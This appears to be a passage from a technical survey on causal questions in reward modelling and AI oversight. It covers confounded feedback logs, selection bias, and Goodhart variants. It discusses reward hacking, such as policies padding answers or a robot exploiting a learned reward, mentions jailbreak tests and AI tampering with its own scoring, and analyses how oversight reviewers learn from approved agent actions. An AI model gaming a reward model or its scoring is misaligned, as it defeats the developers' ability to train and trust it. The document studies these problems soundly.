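Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range flags likely disagreement. They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, treating the rater's objective as hidden. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, known as jailbreaks, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

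| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness judgements | 52% | 73% |
| Standard | Harmlessness judgements | 4% | 50% |
| Standard | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using a pessimistic one | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement comes from using a pessimistic score. With its average score, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. The method needs no record of who the raters were or what they were asked to judge, which makes it useful for old datasets. But HH-RLHF violates the theory's assumption that hidden context is independent of the texts, because its raters wrote different prompts for the two objectives. The 25% in the third row may be partly due to this link as well as to disagreement.

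### Clicks and upvotes

Ordinary website logs contain far more reactions to text than any company could buy from raters, but nobody assigned the texts to readers at random. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb rentals. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on the log could describe a luxury riverside property as affordable. Price is a confounder because it influences both the wording and the bookings.

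Loghmani demonstrated the effect with questions and answers from the Academia section of Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers. Questions and answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer. The votes had already been cast, so the greeting can't have affected them.

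A small language model trained to copy the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers, close to the one day in seven that is a Monday. Loghmani then trained it further with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair without building a separate reward model, and the share rose to 21.2%. The training had amplified a weak link between Monday answers and higher scores. When only one answer in a pair dated from a Monday, that answer had the higher score 958 times and the lower score 887 times, or 52% to 48%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

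The weekday is a real confounder, although it was planted, because it determines the greeting and affects the votes. If the log includes dates, a developer could easily adjust for it by comparing only answers posted on the same weekday, or by subtracting each weekday's average score first.

In a second study, Loghmani compared a model trained on such a log with one trained on direct comparisons. The data came from the news site Upworthy, which ran thousands of experiments that showed different headlines for the same story to different visitors. The log kept one random headline from each experiment, with its click rate. Both models then predicted the winners of other experiments. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained on comparisons scored 0.82 and the model trained on the log scored 0.74.

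The log was clearly useful, but confounding doesn't explain all of the gap. The experimental model was trained on 24,842 pairs of headlines and the other on 8,499 single headlines, with different training objectives. Click rates also rose and fell by month. Loghmani acknowledges that part of this monthly variation could be a real effect of the headlines, for instance if Upworthy's editors changed.

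Developers usually limit how closely a model fits its training data by penalising large weights, and they choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out data. The best strength was 18,000 when tested on held-out logs and 50,000 when tested on held-out experiments. The more heavily penalised model followed the monthly pattern less closely. Held-out logs contain the same monthly pattern as the training logs, so a model that exploits it scores well on them. Even a small number of experiments would help developers choose the penalty.

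### Subtracting a confounder

Loghmani also proposes a correction called DeconfoundLM, which estimates how much the confounder contributes to each outcome, subtracts it, and trains the reward model on what remains. The estimate uses an instrument, a variable that shifts the confounder but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The method requires a log that contains both the confounder and the instrument, and it assumes that the confounder's contribution simply adds to the effect of the text.

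The test is a simulation in which a model writes headlines for sports articles. The goal is a positive headline, but the recorded score also depends on popularity:

score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

In the easier version, popularity depends only on which region's team the headline mentions. In the harder one, it also falls steeply as sentiment rises, with a coefficient of −10.5. The table gives the average sentiment of the headlines after training, compared with 0.45 before:

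| Training signal | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Recorded score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Recorded score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A later workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports an objective score in the harder setting that is over 16% higher than those of ODIN and other baselines. ODIN is a method for removing known influences, such as length, from a reward.

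The third row shows an estimation failure. Popularity is in the data, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data could separate its contribution from that of sentiment. DeconfoundLM separates the two much better with the data available. It is less clear whether they should be separated at all. Substituting popularity into the formula for the harder version gives sentiment a coefficient of 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the recorded score falls slightly as headlines become more positive.

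Loghmani assumes that sad events attract more readers. In that case the event is a confounder, and a more cheerful headline for the same event would not reduce readership. But the simulation computes popularity from the headline itself. Taken literally, its equations imply that a more cheerful headline makes the story less popular and lowers its score. Popularity would then be one way the headline affects the score, −0.05 would be the true effect, and the model trained on the raw score would have learned it correctly. Both accounts produce exactly the same log, so a developer has to know which is true before deciding whether to subtract popularity.

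### A small experiment and a large log

A developer who can't identify the confounders might still be able to collect a small randomised dataset. The doubly robust method of Lin and colleagues predicts readers' responses from a large log, then corrects those predictions with the randomised data, for which the assignment probabilities are known.

The researchers trained versions of the language model Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 judge 2,000 pairs of texts for each comparison. Their baseline used only predicted responses, which they regard as close to ordinary RLHF. The doubly robust version beat this baseline 56% of the time at writing less hateful comments. For persuasive texts about Hong Kong, it won 48% of the time, while plain importance weighting won 54%. The differences are small, and persuasiveness is hard to judge. Agreement was 0.17 among human judges and 0.22 between human judges and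 GPT-4, on a standard scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

To test the effect of confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every outcome in the Hong Kong data, so that a rating of 60 became −60, and trained the prediction model on the result. The method that relied on predictions alone did worse, with its original version beating the one trained on reversed ratings in 54.6% of 600 comparisons. The doubly robust method did better with the reversed predictions, which won 54.4% of the time. The paper does not explain this improvement. It may mean that the original predictions, which came from a simple regression on word categories, were not much help.

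Lin and colleagues compare the reversal to a crowd of "haters" who seek out a celebrity's posts to attack them, but no variable in the data influences both the text and the rating, so there is nothing to adjust for. Every label is wrong, and restoring the signs would fix them all. The experiment is therefore evidence that randomised data can protect against bad predictions in general, which would include confounded ones. The protection was also weaker than in the theory, because the researchers replaced the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a language model, which they found worked better.

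### Reactions that users never give

Most chatbot users never rate an answer. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes instead. The method is designed to account for mistaken reactions and for people being more likely to react to answers they feel strongly about.

For the mistakes, the method models how errors arise and adjusts the training loss so that it equals, on average, the loss that correct labels would have given. The principle is the same as in correcting a simple percentage. Suppose 20% of people who like an answer press the wrong button, as do 10% of people who dislike it. If 60% like the answer, the recorded figure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%. Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

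(0.52 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.60

To correct for missing reactions, *CausalRM* estimates the probability that a user will give feedback on a given answer and weights each reaction by the inverse of that probability. Answers that rarely attract feedback then count as much in training as those that often do. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, after RLHF with the resulting reward models. These gains could come from either correction, so they don't measure how much bias the missing reactions caused.

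Weights that depend only on the answer can correct the balance between answers, but not the balance between people who liked an answer and people who didn't. Suppose 1,000 people read an opinionated answer and half of them like it. Of those who like it, 60% react, compared with 20% of the rest, so the log has 300 upvotes and 100 downvotes, or 75% approval. On average, 40% of readers react to this answer, so each reaction gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted totals are 750 upvotes and 250 downvotes, which is still 75% approval, even though only 50% of readers liked the answer. To correct this, the log would need to include something, such as users' past behaviour, that accounts for the link between liking an answer and reacting to it. Without that information, the log has the same self-censoring problem as the satisfaction survey.

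Despite the method's name, its first correction addresses label noise and its second addresses selection bias, so neither deals with confounding. In the second case, as in the satisfaction survey, the developer is asking what silent users already think, not what effect a different answer would have.

Clicks and copies raise a further difficulty, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or may just have read it. If 30% of users copy an answer, the log alone can't show whether 30% liked it and all of them copied it, or 60% liked it and half of them did.

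Chat transcripts capture more kinds of user reactions, such as complaints and thanks. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues extracted 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained a reward model directly on them without using pairs of answers. Careful extraction can reduce label noise, but it can't recover the opinions of users who left without reacting.

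The methods in this area therefore solve different problems and need different records:

| Method | What it can correct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar: objective as an input | Confounding by the rater's objective | The objective, and some mismatched cases |
| Lin and colleagues: doubly robust training | Confounding and other errors in predicted responses | Some randomly assigned texts, with their probabilities |
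| Loghmani: subtracting the confounder | Confounding | The confounder, an instrument, and knowledge that the text doesn't influence the confounder |
| *CausalRM*: weights | Selection bias | Answers that got no reaction, and whatever links reacting to liking |
| *CausalRM*: adjusted loss | Label noise | Error rates, known or estimated |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues: range of scores | None of these, but it flags disagreement | Comparisons only |

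A company that runs its own chatbot can replace several of these assumptions with data. It can randomly vary the answers in a small share of conversations, which removes confounding in those conversations. It can also ask a random sample of users for ratings, and if nearly all of them reply, little selection bias remains. A developer who downloads data from somebody else's forum can do neither and has only what the forum recorded.

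## Is reward hacking a causal mistake?

Reward hacking happens when a policy earns high scores from a reward model without producing better answers. In the standard example, reward models often score long answers above short ones that are just as informative, so a language model trained on the scores learns to pad its answers. Many researchers regard this length bias as a causal error, in which the reward model gives higher scores for a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) attributes three failures of AI, including reward hacking, to "causal blindness".

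### Three reasons why long answers score well

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are long, and users approve of 70% of the long answers and 50% of the short ones. At least three different situations could produce these numbers.

Users may like long answers because they look as if more work went into them, even if they are no better than short ones. Length then does cause approval, and a reward model that favours long answers correctly predicts what users will approve of. If the company wants useful answers and not just impressive ones, approval is the wrong label to train on.

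Length may instead correlate with quality. In that case, users care only about whether an answer covers what they need, and answers that cover more tend to be longer. A reward model could predict approval from either coverage or length, and length is much easier to detect.

The link between an answer's length and its rating may instead be confounded by something unrecorded that influences both. Suppose half of the users are subscribers, but the log omits who subscribes. The company's software gives long answers to subscribers 75% of the time and to everyone else 25% of the time. Subscribers approve of 80% of answers and other users approve of 40%, whatever the length or quality. Long answers then get 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% approval and short ones get 50%.

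Two experiments would tell these situations apart. The company could assign long and short answers to users at random. It could also pad some short answers without adding content, and assign those at random too.

| Why long answers do well | Log: long, short | Random assignment: long, short | Random assignment: padded short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like length | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% | 70% |
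| Length goes with quality | 70%, 50% | 70%, 50% | 50% |
| Subscribers get longer answers | 70%, 50% | 60%, 60% | 60% |

The remedies also differ. If users like length, more ratings of the same kind will reflect the same preference, so the company needs a different label, such as whether the answer solved the user's problem. If length correlates with quality, the labels are fine, but the company needs ratings of padded answers and of short, complete ones. Only the subscriber case requires causal inference, and there, recording who subscribes and adjusting for it would be enough.

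Padding an answer without changing anything else is hard, because a language model asked to lengthen a text may also change its tone. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, lengthen an answer, shorten the result again, and compare the lengthened version with the shortened one. Since a language model has rewritten both, any general effect of rewriting should mostly cancel out.

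Real data probably mix these explanations, but confounding seems the least likely in ordinary comparison data. The same rater judges both answers in a pair, so a rater's generosity can't favour one over the other. If the policy also sampled both answers from the prompt alone, nothing about the rater influenced which one was longer. The idea that people like length has more support. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that human annotators often prefer longer answers even when the content is the same.

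### Is content a confounder?

Someone might object that when longer answers tend to be better, the content of an answer is a confounder, because having more to say makes an answer longer and also makes people like it more. In Kim, Oh and Lee's diagram, content and length separately influence the text and may also affect each other. They compare length bias to the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth might explain.

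If the action is "make the answer longer", the objection is correct. But a policy chooses a whole text, and the reward model receives that text as input, so the content is observed. As long as the policy samples its texts from the prompt alone, nothing confounds their ratings. A reward model that had learned the approval rate of every possible text would therefore score padded answers correctly, however strongly a policy was optimized against it. Real reward models fail because their training data contain few padded answers, so the overlap is poor. Where there are no padded answers at all, the data can't determine whether length or content matters.

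### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that this problem can ruin a policy even without confounding or wrong labels. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons. A known reward function generated the comparisons, and the models received all the information they needed to reconstruct it. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

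| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the better one, so the fault was in the reward model rather than the reinforcement learning.

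The feeding task shows how such an accurate model can still fail. In almost all of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, when it should have learned to reward a shorter distance. Suppose the signed difference is 10 cm when the spoon is in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and −10 cm behind the head. Both rules give a higher reward at 0 than at 10, so they agree on nearly every recorded attempt. But the learned rule gives an even higher reward at −10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

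Irrelevant inputs also hurt the robot's performance. The true reward for reaching the target did not depend on the speeds and angles of the robot's joints, but the reward model received them as inputs. The robot performed better as the researchers removed more of these distractor features. Removing them also slightly improved the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. But accuracy was a poor guide to performance overall, and in some experiments the policy got worse as accuracy rose. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and asking for further feedback during training.

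Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a similar pattern in text. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, and varied how strongly features of the answers were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where those features were correlated differently. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. An ordinary test would not have revealed this loss, because accuracy on data like the training set barely changed.

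Even a correlation of 0.9 between two features leaves some overlap. If each feature is present in half of the answers, one answer in twenty has one feature without the other. In a limited dataset, such answers are too rare to influence training much, like the few frames in which the driver's dashboard light was on without a pedestrian present, or off with one present.

### Counterfactual pairs and stated reasons

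Kim and colleagues try to supply the missing cases artificially. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways, changing either the length but not the meaning or the meaning but not the length. They then used an existing reward model to choose between the answers in each pair. They classified a pair as biased if changing only the length reversed the model's choice in more than half of the comparisons, which happened with 47% of the pairs.

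Suppose the reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A was shortened to the same length. In such cases, Kim and colleagues added the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B labeled as the better answer. They also trained the model to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content.

On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model matched their preference 25% of the time, and the retrained one 49%. Retraining removed the bias, but the model still did no better than chance on these pairs. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, average accuracy rose from 49% to 51%, which is also close to guessing. The language model trained on the new scores did better than these figures suggest. Its answers were 45% shorter than with the original reward model, and its win rate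 against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 28% to 33%, or from 19% to 37% after a correction for length.

This method could equally be called "data augmentation", the usual term for adding artificial training examples. The causal framing did help with the choice of examples, since each rewrite is meant to change only one thing. But the labels are based on the assumption that length shouldn't count. Some users may find a longer explanation easier to follow, and the new labels then go against their preference. A causal diagram can't settle whether it is right to ignore that preference. A developer could at least learn whether people like length by showing the rewritten pairs to raters, which would be the padding experiment.

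Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, propose asking people to give a reason with each choice. Suppose a robot can pick up either a large red box or a small blue one, and a person always prefers the large red one. The choices don't reveal whether size or colour matters, but "because it is larger" does. A language model converts the reason into a list of numbers, ψ. The method then splits φ, the reward model's representation of what the robot did, into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

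φ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ + remainder

During training, the part along ψ has to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any effect the remainder has on the reward.

An experiment with simulated cubes tested this. In training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it. The colours were then swapped. An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks got 60% of the picking comparisons right, and the stricter version of the new method got 82%. When the models worked from camera images, the new method got 71% right and the ordinary model only 17%, because it followed the colour. More comparisons of the same kind helped the ordinary model little, as one would expect if the choices don't determine the answer. With twice as many, the new method reached 91%.

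Much of the improvement came from the penalty. With swapped colours, the method's average accuracy over both tasks was 87% with the penalty and 73% without it, hardly better than the ordinary model's 71%. Statisticians and machine learning researchers would call this an invariance penalty, because it penalises the model when its score changes with certain features. The person's reason determines which features are exempt from the penalty.

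Reasons are a sensible remedy for underdetermination because they contain information that the choices lack, but reasons from only one task might not be enough. The model has to learn what "larger" looks like, and if the larger cube were always red, it could learn that "larger" means red. The second task, with the opposite colours, makes that mistake less likely. Hwang and colleagues generated the choices and reasons by computer, whereas a human rater might say "it is more accurate" about an answer they preferred because it was long. The method would then attribute the preference to accuracy.

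### Finding the relevant features automatically

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method meant to find the irrelevant features without anybody naming them. The method is called CausalRM, but it is unrelated to the CausalRM that learns from clicks and upvotes. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, c and n, and computes the score only from c. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from n, while n is trained to make that harder. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original representation from c and n together, so that information isn't lost in the split. A further penalty limits how much information c contains.

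Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 85.6% in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, up from 83.0% and 59.7% with an ordinary reward model. A language model trained on the scores solved 74.0% of test problems like those in its training data, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 72.5% with the best rival method.

The researchers also planted a spurious feature in the training data by putting the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Planting the phrase reduced the ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of data by 11.4 percentage points, but CausalRM's by only 1.7.

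The training objective doesn't seem to explain this. In 68% of training pairs, exactly one answer has the planted phrase, and that answer is preferred 94% of the time. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time. Without the planted phrase, CausalRM was right only 72% of the time. The phrase therefore predicts preference very well in the training data, and nothing there marks it as irrelevant. The second network should drive the phrase out of n, and the need to reconstruct the original should then push it into c, where it can affect the score. Perhaps the limit on c keeps it out, or training stops short of the best solution. In any case, the method can't have produced this result by identifying what causes people's preferences.

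Yang and colleagues aim for "causal invariance", which they define as the score being statistically independent of irrelevant features such as length. That differs from requiring that padding an answer leave its score unchanged. If longer proofs are more often complete, a good reward model should give them higher scores on average, even though padding a proof should not raise its score. Their length test partly avoids this problem by comparing only preferred answers. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, whereas the other reward models gave clearly higher scores to shorter solutions, the reverse of the usual bias. Their diagram contains no common cause of text and rating, so the method has no confounder to remove. One could describe the method without causal terms, as a limit on information combined with an adversary.

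Lu and colleagues reward relevance to the prompt instead. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. The decoder's error, s, should be small for answers that deal with the question. Padding and flattery look much the same whatever the question was, so they shouldn't help. The reward model then minimises the sum of

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) + k × (s(winner) − s(loser)))

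over all pairs, where k sets the strength of the correction. The best-fitting score turns out to be the ordinary score minus k × s, so the method amounts to deducting points for straying from the prompt.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, Lu and colleagues' method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. RRM, a method that adds artificial examples to the training data, reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did better, 75.5% to 74.5%, although Lu and colleagues had to adapt it to their kind of training. Given a lengthened answer and its shortened version, the ordinary reward model scored the shorter one higher 25% of the time. Their model did so 48% of the time, which is close to an even split.

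The decoder's error measures relevance, not quality. It was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 88% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected. Relevance can also be the wrong thing to reward. A refusal to help with a dangerous request looks off-topic, and the smaller model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 83% to 79%.

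Lu and colleagues conclude that their method removes such artefacts, z, "as a confounder". But in their diagram, z is independent of both the prompt and the user's intention, so it can't confound the effect of either. They also derive an average treatment effect, which is how much using their correction in training changes the gap between the scores of winning and losing responses. Any change to a training procedure has a treatment effect in this sense.

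### Pretraining data and instruments

Xia and colleagues (2024) argue that the prompt and the pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from, both confound the relation between the model and its outputs. Their method gives more weight to examples where there is a large difference between the rewards of the original model and the model in training. In a public review of the paper, ACL ARR's *Meta Review of Paper1770 by Area Chair mboG* (2024), the area chair called this "an easy tweak to PPO", the reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on. Xia and colleagues agreed that they were rescaling the loss for each sample. In their experiments, the change lowered a measure of toxicity from 0.083 to 0.049 without making the text less fluent.

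Their success doesn't show that pretraining data are a confounder. Pretraining data influence a model's output only by shaping its parameters. After that, the output depends on the parameters, the prompt and some random numbers. Similarly, the coin in a randomised trial isn't a confounder, because it influences patients' health only by deciding who gets the treatment. A developer can find out how a change in parameters affects the output by running both versions on the same prompts.

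The prompt would be a confounder if it influenced both the model and the output. Xia and colleagues say it influences both, because language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. One reviewer at ACL ARR doubted that this justified an arrow from the prompt to the model. The doubt seems reasonable, because examples in a prompt change what the model computes but not its parameters. Even if the arrow belonged there, the developer has the prompt and can hold it fixed.

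Fokoué draws a diagram of reward hacking:

D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y

Here D is the answer, X its surface features, Ŷ the reward model's estimate, U the unobserved aspects of people's preferences and Y their true preference. A confounder would have to influence both D and Y, but no arrow points to D. No path of arrows leads from D to Y either, so the diagram, taken literally, implies that nothing a chatbot writes can affect whether people like its answer, which would leave no effect to estimate.

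Fokoué's remedy is an instrument, Z, that affects people's preferences only through the quality of the answer. The example is a set of randomly assigned templates that fix an answer's format independently of its content. The estimate would be

effect of quality = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how two quantities vary together and D now stands for quality. With a single template, used for a random half of the answers, this is the template's effect on ratings divided by its effect on quality. Suppose the template raises ratings by 0.5 points because readers like bullet points, and lowers quality by 0.1 because some content no longer fits. The estimate is then 0.5 / −0.1 = −5, as if better content made people like answers less. If the template leaves quality alone, as intended, the formula divides by zero.

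An instrument for quality must change quality and affect ratings only through that change, but a template mainly changes the format. Randomly assigning templates would still be worth trying as an experiment on format. Comparing average ratings with and without the template would show how much readers like bullet points, without the need for an instrument.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

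| Kind | Example with a reward model | What the developer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top-scoring answers owe part of their scores to luck | A correction for noise |
| Extremal | Answers improve up to 500 words, and the policy writes 5,000 | Data on extreme cases |
| Causal | The policy adds length, which went with quality but doesn't create it | The effect of adding length |
| Adversarial | Website owners write pages to please an AI system that ranks them | Knowledge of how other people will respond |

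The regressional kind needs nothing beyond ordinary statistics. Suppose an answer's quality is 1, 2 or 3, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an error of −1, 0 or 1, with all nine combinations equally likely. A score of 4 is possible only with a quality of 3 and an error of 1. A score of 3 could be a 3 with no error or a 2 with an error of 1, so those answers have an average quality of 2.5. The full list is:

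| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

A developer who keeps only the answers that score 4 gets an average quality of 3, one point lower than the score. The errors are pure chance, so there is no confounder. The developer can correct the scores with a prediction formula, average quality = 1 + score / 2, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy.

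The adversarial kind does involve cause and effect, since people change their behaviour because of the measure. But the developer's difficulty is that the website owners had no reason to please the ranking system before it existed, so older data contain no trace of their response. (An AI system that tampers with its own scoring process raises a related question about incentives.)

Only the causal kind depends on the difference between observing a feature and changing it. In the example where length is correlated with quality, users approve of 60% of all answers. If the company generates several answers to each question and shows only long ones, approval rises to about 70%, because long answers are better on average. If it pads every answer instead, approval stays at 60%. Hwang and colleagues call this second type of failure "Causal Goodhart", in which a policy pursues features that accompany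 good behaviour without causing it.

Reinforcement learning from a reward model falls somewhere between selecting among a model's answers and padding them. It makes some texts more likely and others less likely, which at first resembles selecting among answers the model already writes. With enough training, most answers may be padded ones that the original model almost never produced. The reward model's scores keep rising throughout, so a developer can't tell from them when this happens. The developer can find out by periodically having people rate a fresh sample of the model's answers, provided those people don't like length for its own sake.

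## Which questions in overseeing AI systems are causal?

Developers oversee AI systems by testing them before release, reviewing their actions and reading the reasoning they write before they answer. These methods raise several questions with different estimands, and data that answer one may be useless for another.

### Predicting behaviour from tests

When customers' tasks differ from the test tasks only in how common each kind is (a shift with overlap), reweighting the test results is enough to predict the system's performance. Prediction is harder when the system will work under conditions the tests didn't include.

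Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can still conclude in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the AI behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever works best according to that model. They also assume that the observer can see how well each decision turned out by the AI's own standard. Their third assumption is that the AI is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it trained. The model may be wrong about other environments.

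In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The outcome depends on the treatment, on the patient's blood pressure and on unrecorded things such as fitness. There are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | fails | works |
| 2 | poor | fails | works |
| 3 | poor | works | fails |
| 4 | good | works | works |
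| 5 | poor | fails | fails |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Kinds 1 and 4 had good blood pressure without it, so for them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. But nobody has seen how the treatments work for the other three kinds when their blood pressure is good. Treatment 1 could therefore work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%.

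Bellot and colleagues construct two models that both fit the table. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% of them and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with either model would have behaved the same way in training, but an AI with the first would now choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

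Their first theorem gives the general condition. Write z for the state that the intervention imposes, here good blood pressure. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, success) > P_d*(z, success) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the worst case for d, in which it fails for everyone who was not already in state z. The right side is the best case for d*, in which it works for all of those people. In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 30%. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 72% and the best case for treatment 0 would be 37%, so the AI would certainly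 choose treatment 1.

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the original example, treatment 1 might be worse than treatment 0 by as much as 40 percentage points. That bound rises to 55 points in one illustration if the AI's model is only roughly right about its training environment, and to 64 if the AI pursues a goal that only tends to go with the recorded outcome. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, they can't rule out any decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range again.

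Some of the AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, however long someone watches it. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of women. The AI's model might imply that the treatment would have worked for none of the same patients had they been men, or for all of them. The AI's behaviour is consistent with either, so an observer can't tell whether the AI regards its decisions as fair in this counterfactual sense.

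The hospital's question is causal in the strict sense, because the second drug is an intervention on blood pressure and fitness confounds the relation between blood pressure and recovery. The result is closely related to the causal hierarchy theorem. But the hospital also has to predict what the AI will choose, a difficulty that ordinary causal inference doesn't have. A randomised trial of the second drug would show which treatment works better, but the AI might still choose the other one, because its model was right only about the old conditions. The hospital can find out more directly by giving the AI some cases that involve the second drug and recording its choices. The bounds matter mainly for conditions that nobody can stage in advance, and they apply only to systems that pursue a goal fairly consistently, which some language models may not do.

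### Learning only from approved cases

Many companies let people approve or block what an AI agent proposes to do, and would like to train an automatic reviewer on the results. But nobody learns what a blocked action would have done. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the AI system recommended refusing a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. But there were no repayment records for loans that the officer had refused and the system recommended approving.

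Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, policing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests to delete folders, and the requests all look alike in the log. Reviewers know from talking to colleagues which folders people still use, but they don't write this down.

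| Folder | Requests | Approved | Harmful deletions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in use | 400 | 40 | 32 |
| Abandoned | 600 | 540 | 27 |

The log contains 580 approved deletions, of which 59, or 10%, did harm. An automatic reviewer trained on it might rate such deletions as fairly safe and approve them all. Approving them all would cause 350 harmful deletions out of 1,000, or 35%, because 80% of deletions would do harm when the folder is in use and 5% when it isn't.

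This is confounding, because whether anyone uses the folder influences both the reviewer's decision and the harm, just as expertise influenced both the style of an answer and its rating. If the reviewers had recorded whether each folder was in use, the adjustment formula would give a rate of harm of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35. Without that record, the 420 blocked deletions might all have been harmless or all harmful, so the rate is between 6% and 48%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same kind of conclusion for judges who see more than the record contains. An analyst can get only a range unless they assume both that the unrecorded information causes no confounding and that there is overlap.

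Overlap can fail even when the log is complete. If every reviewer always blocks deletions on the payments server, adjustment can't show what those deletions would have done. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections for sample selection often fail for selective labels even when there are no unrecorded factors. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps, which is reasonable if the experts' consistent decisions are correct.

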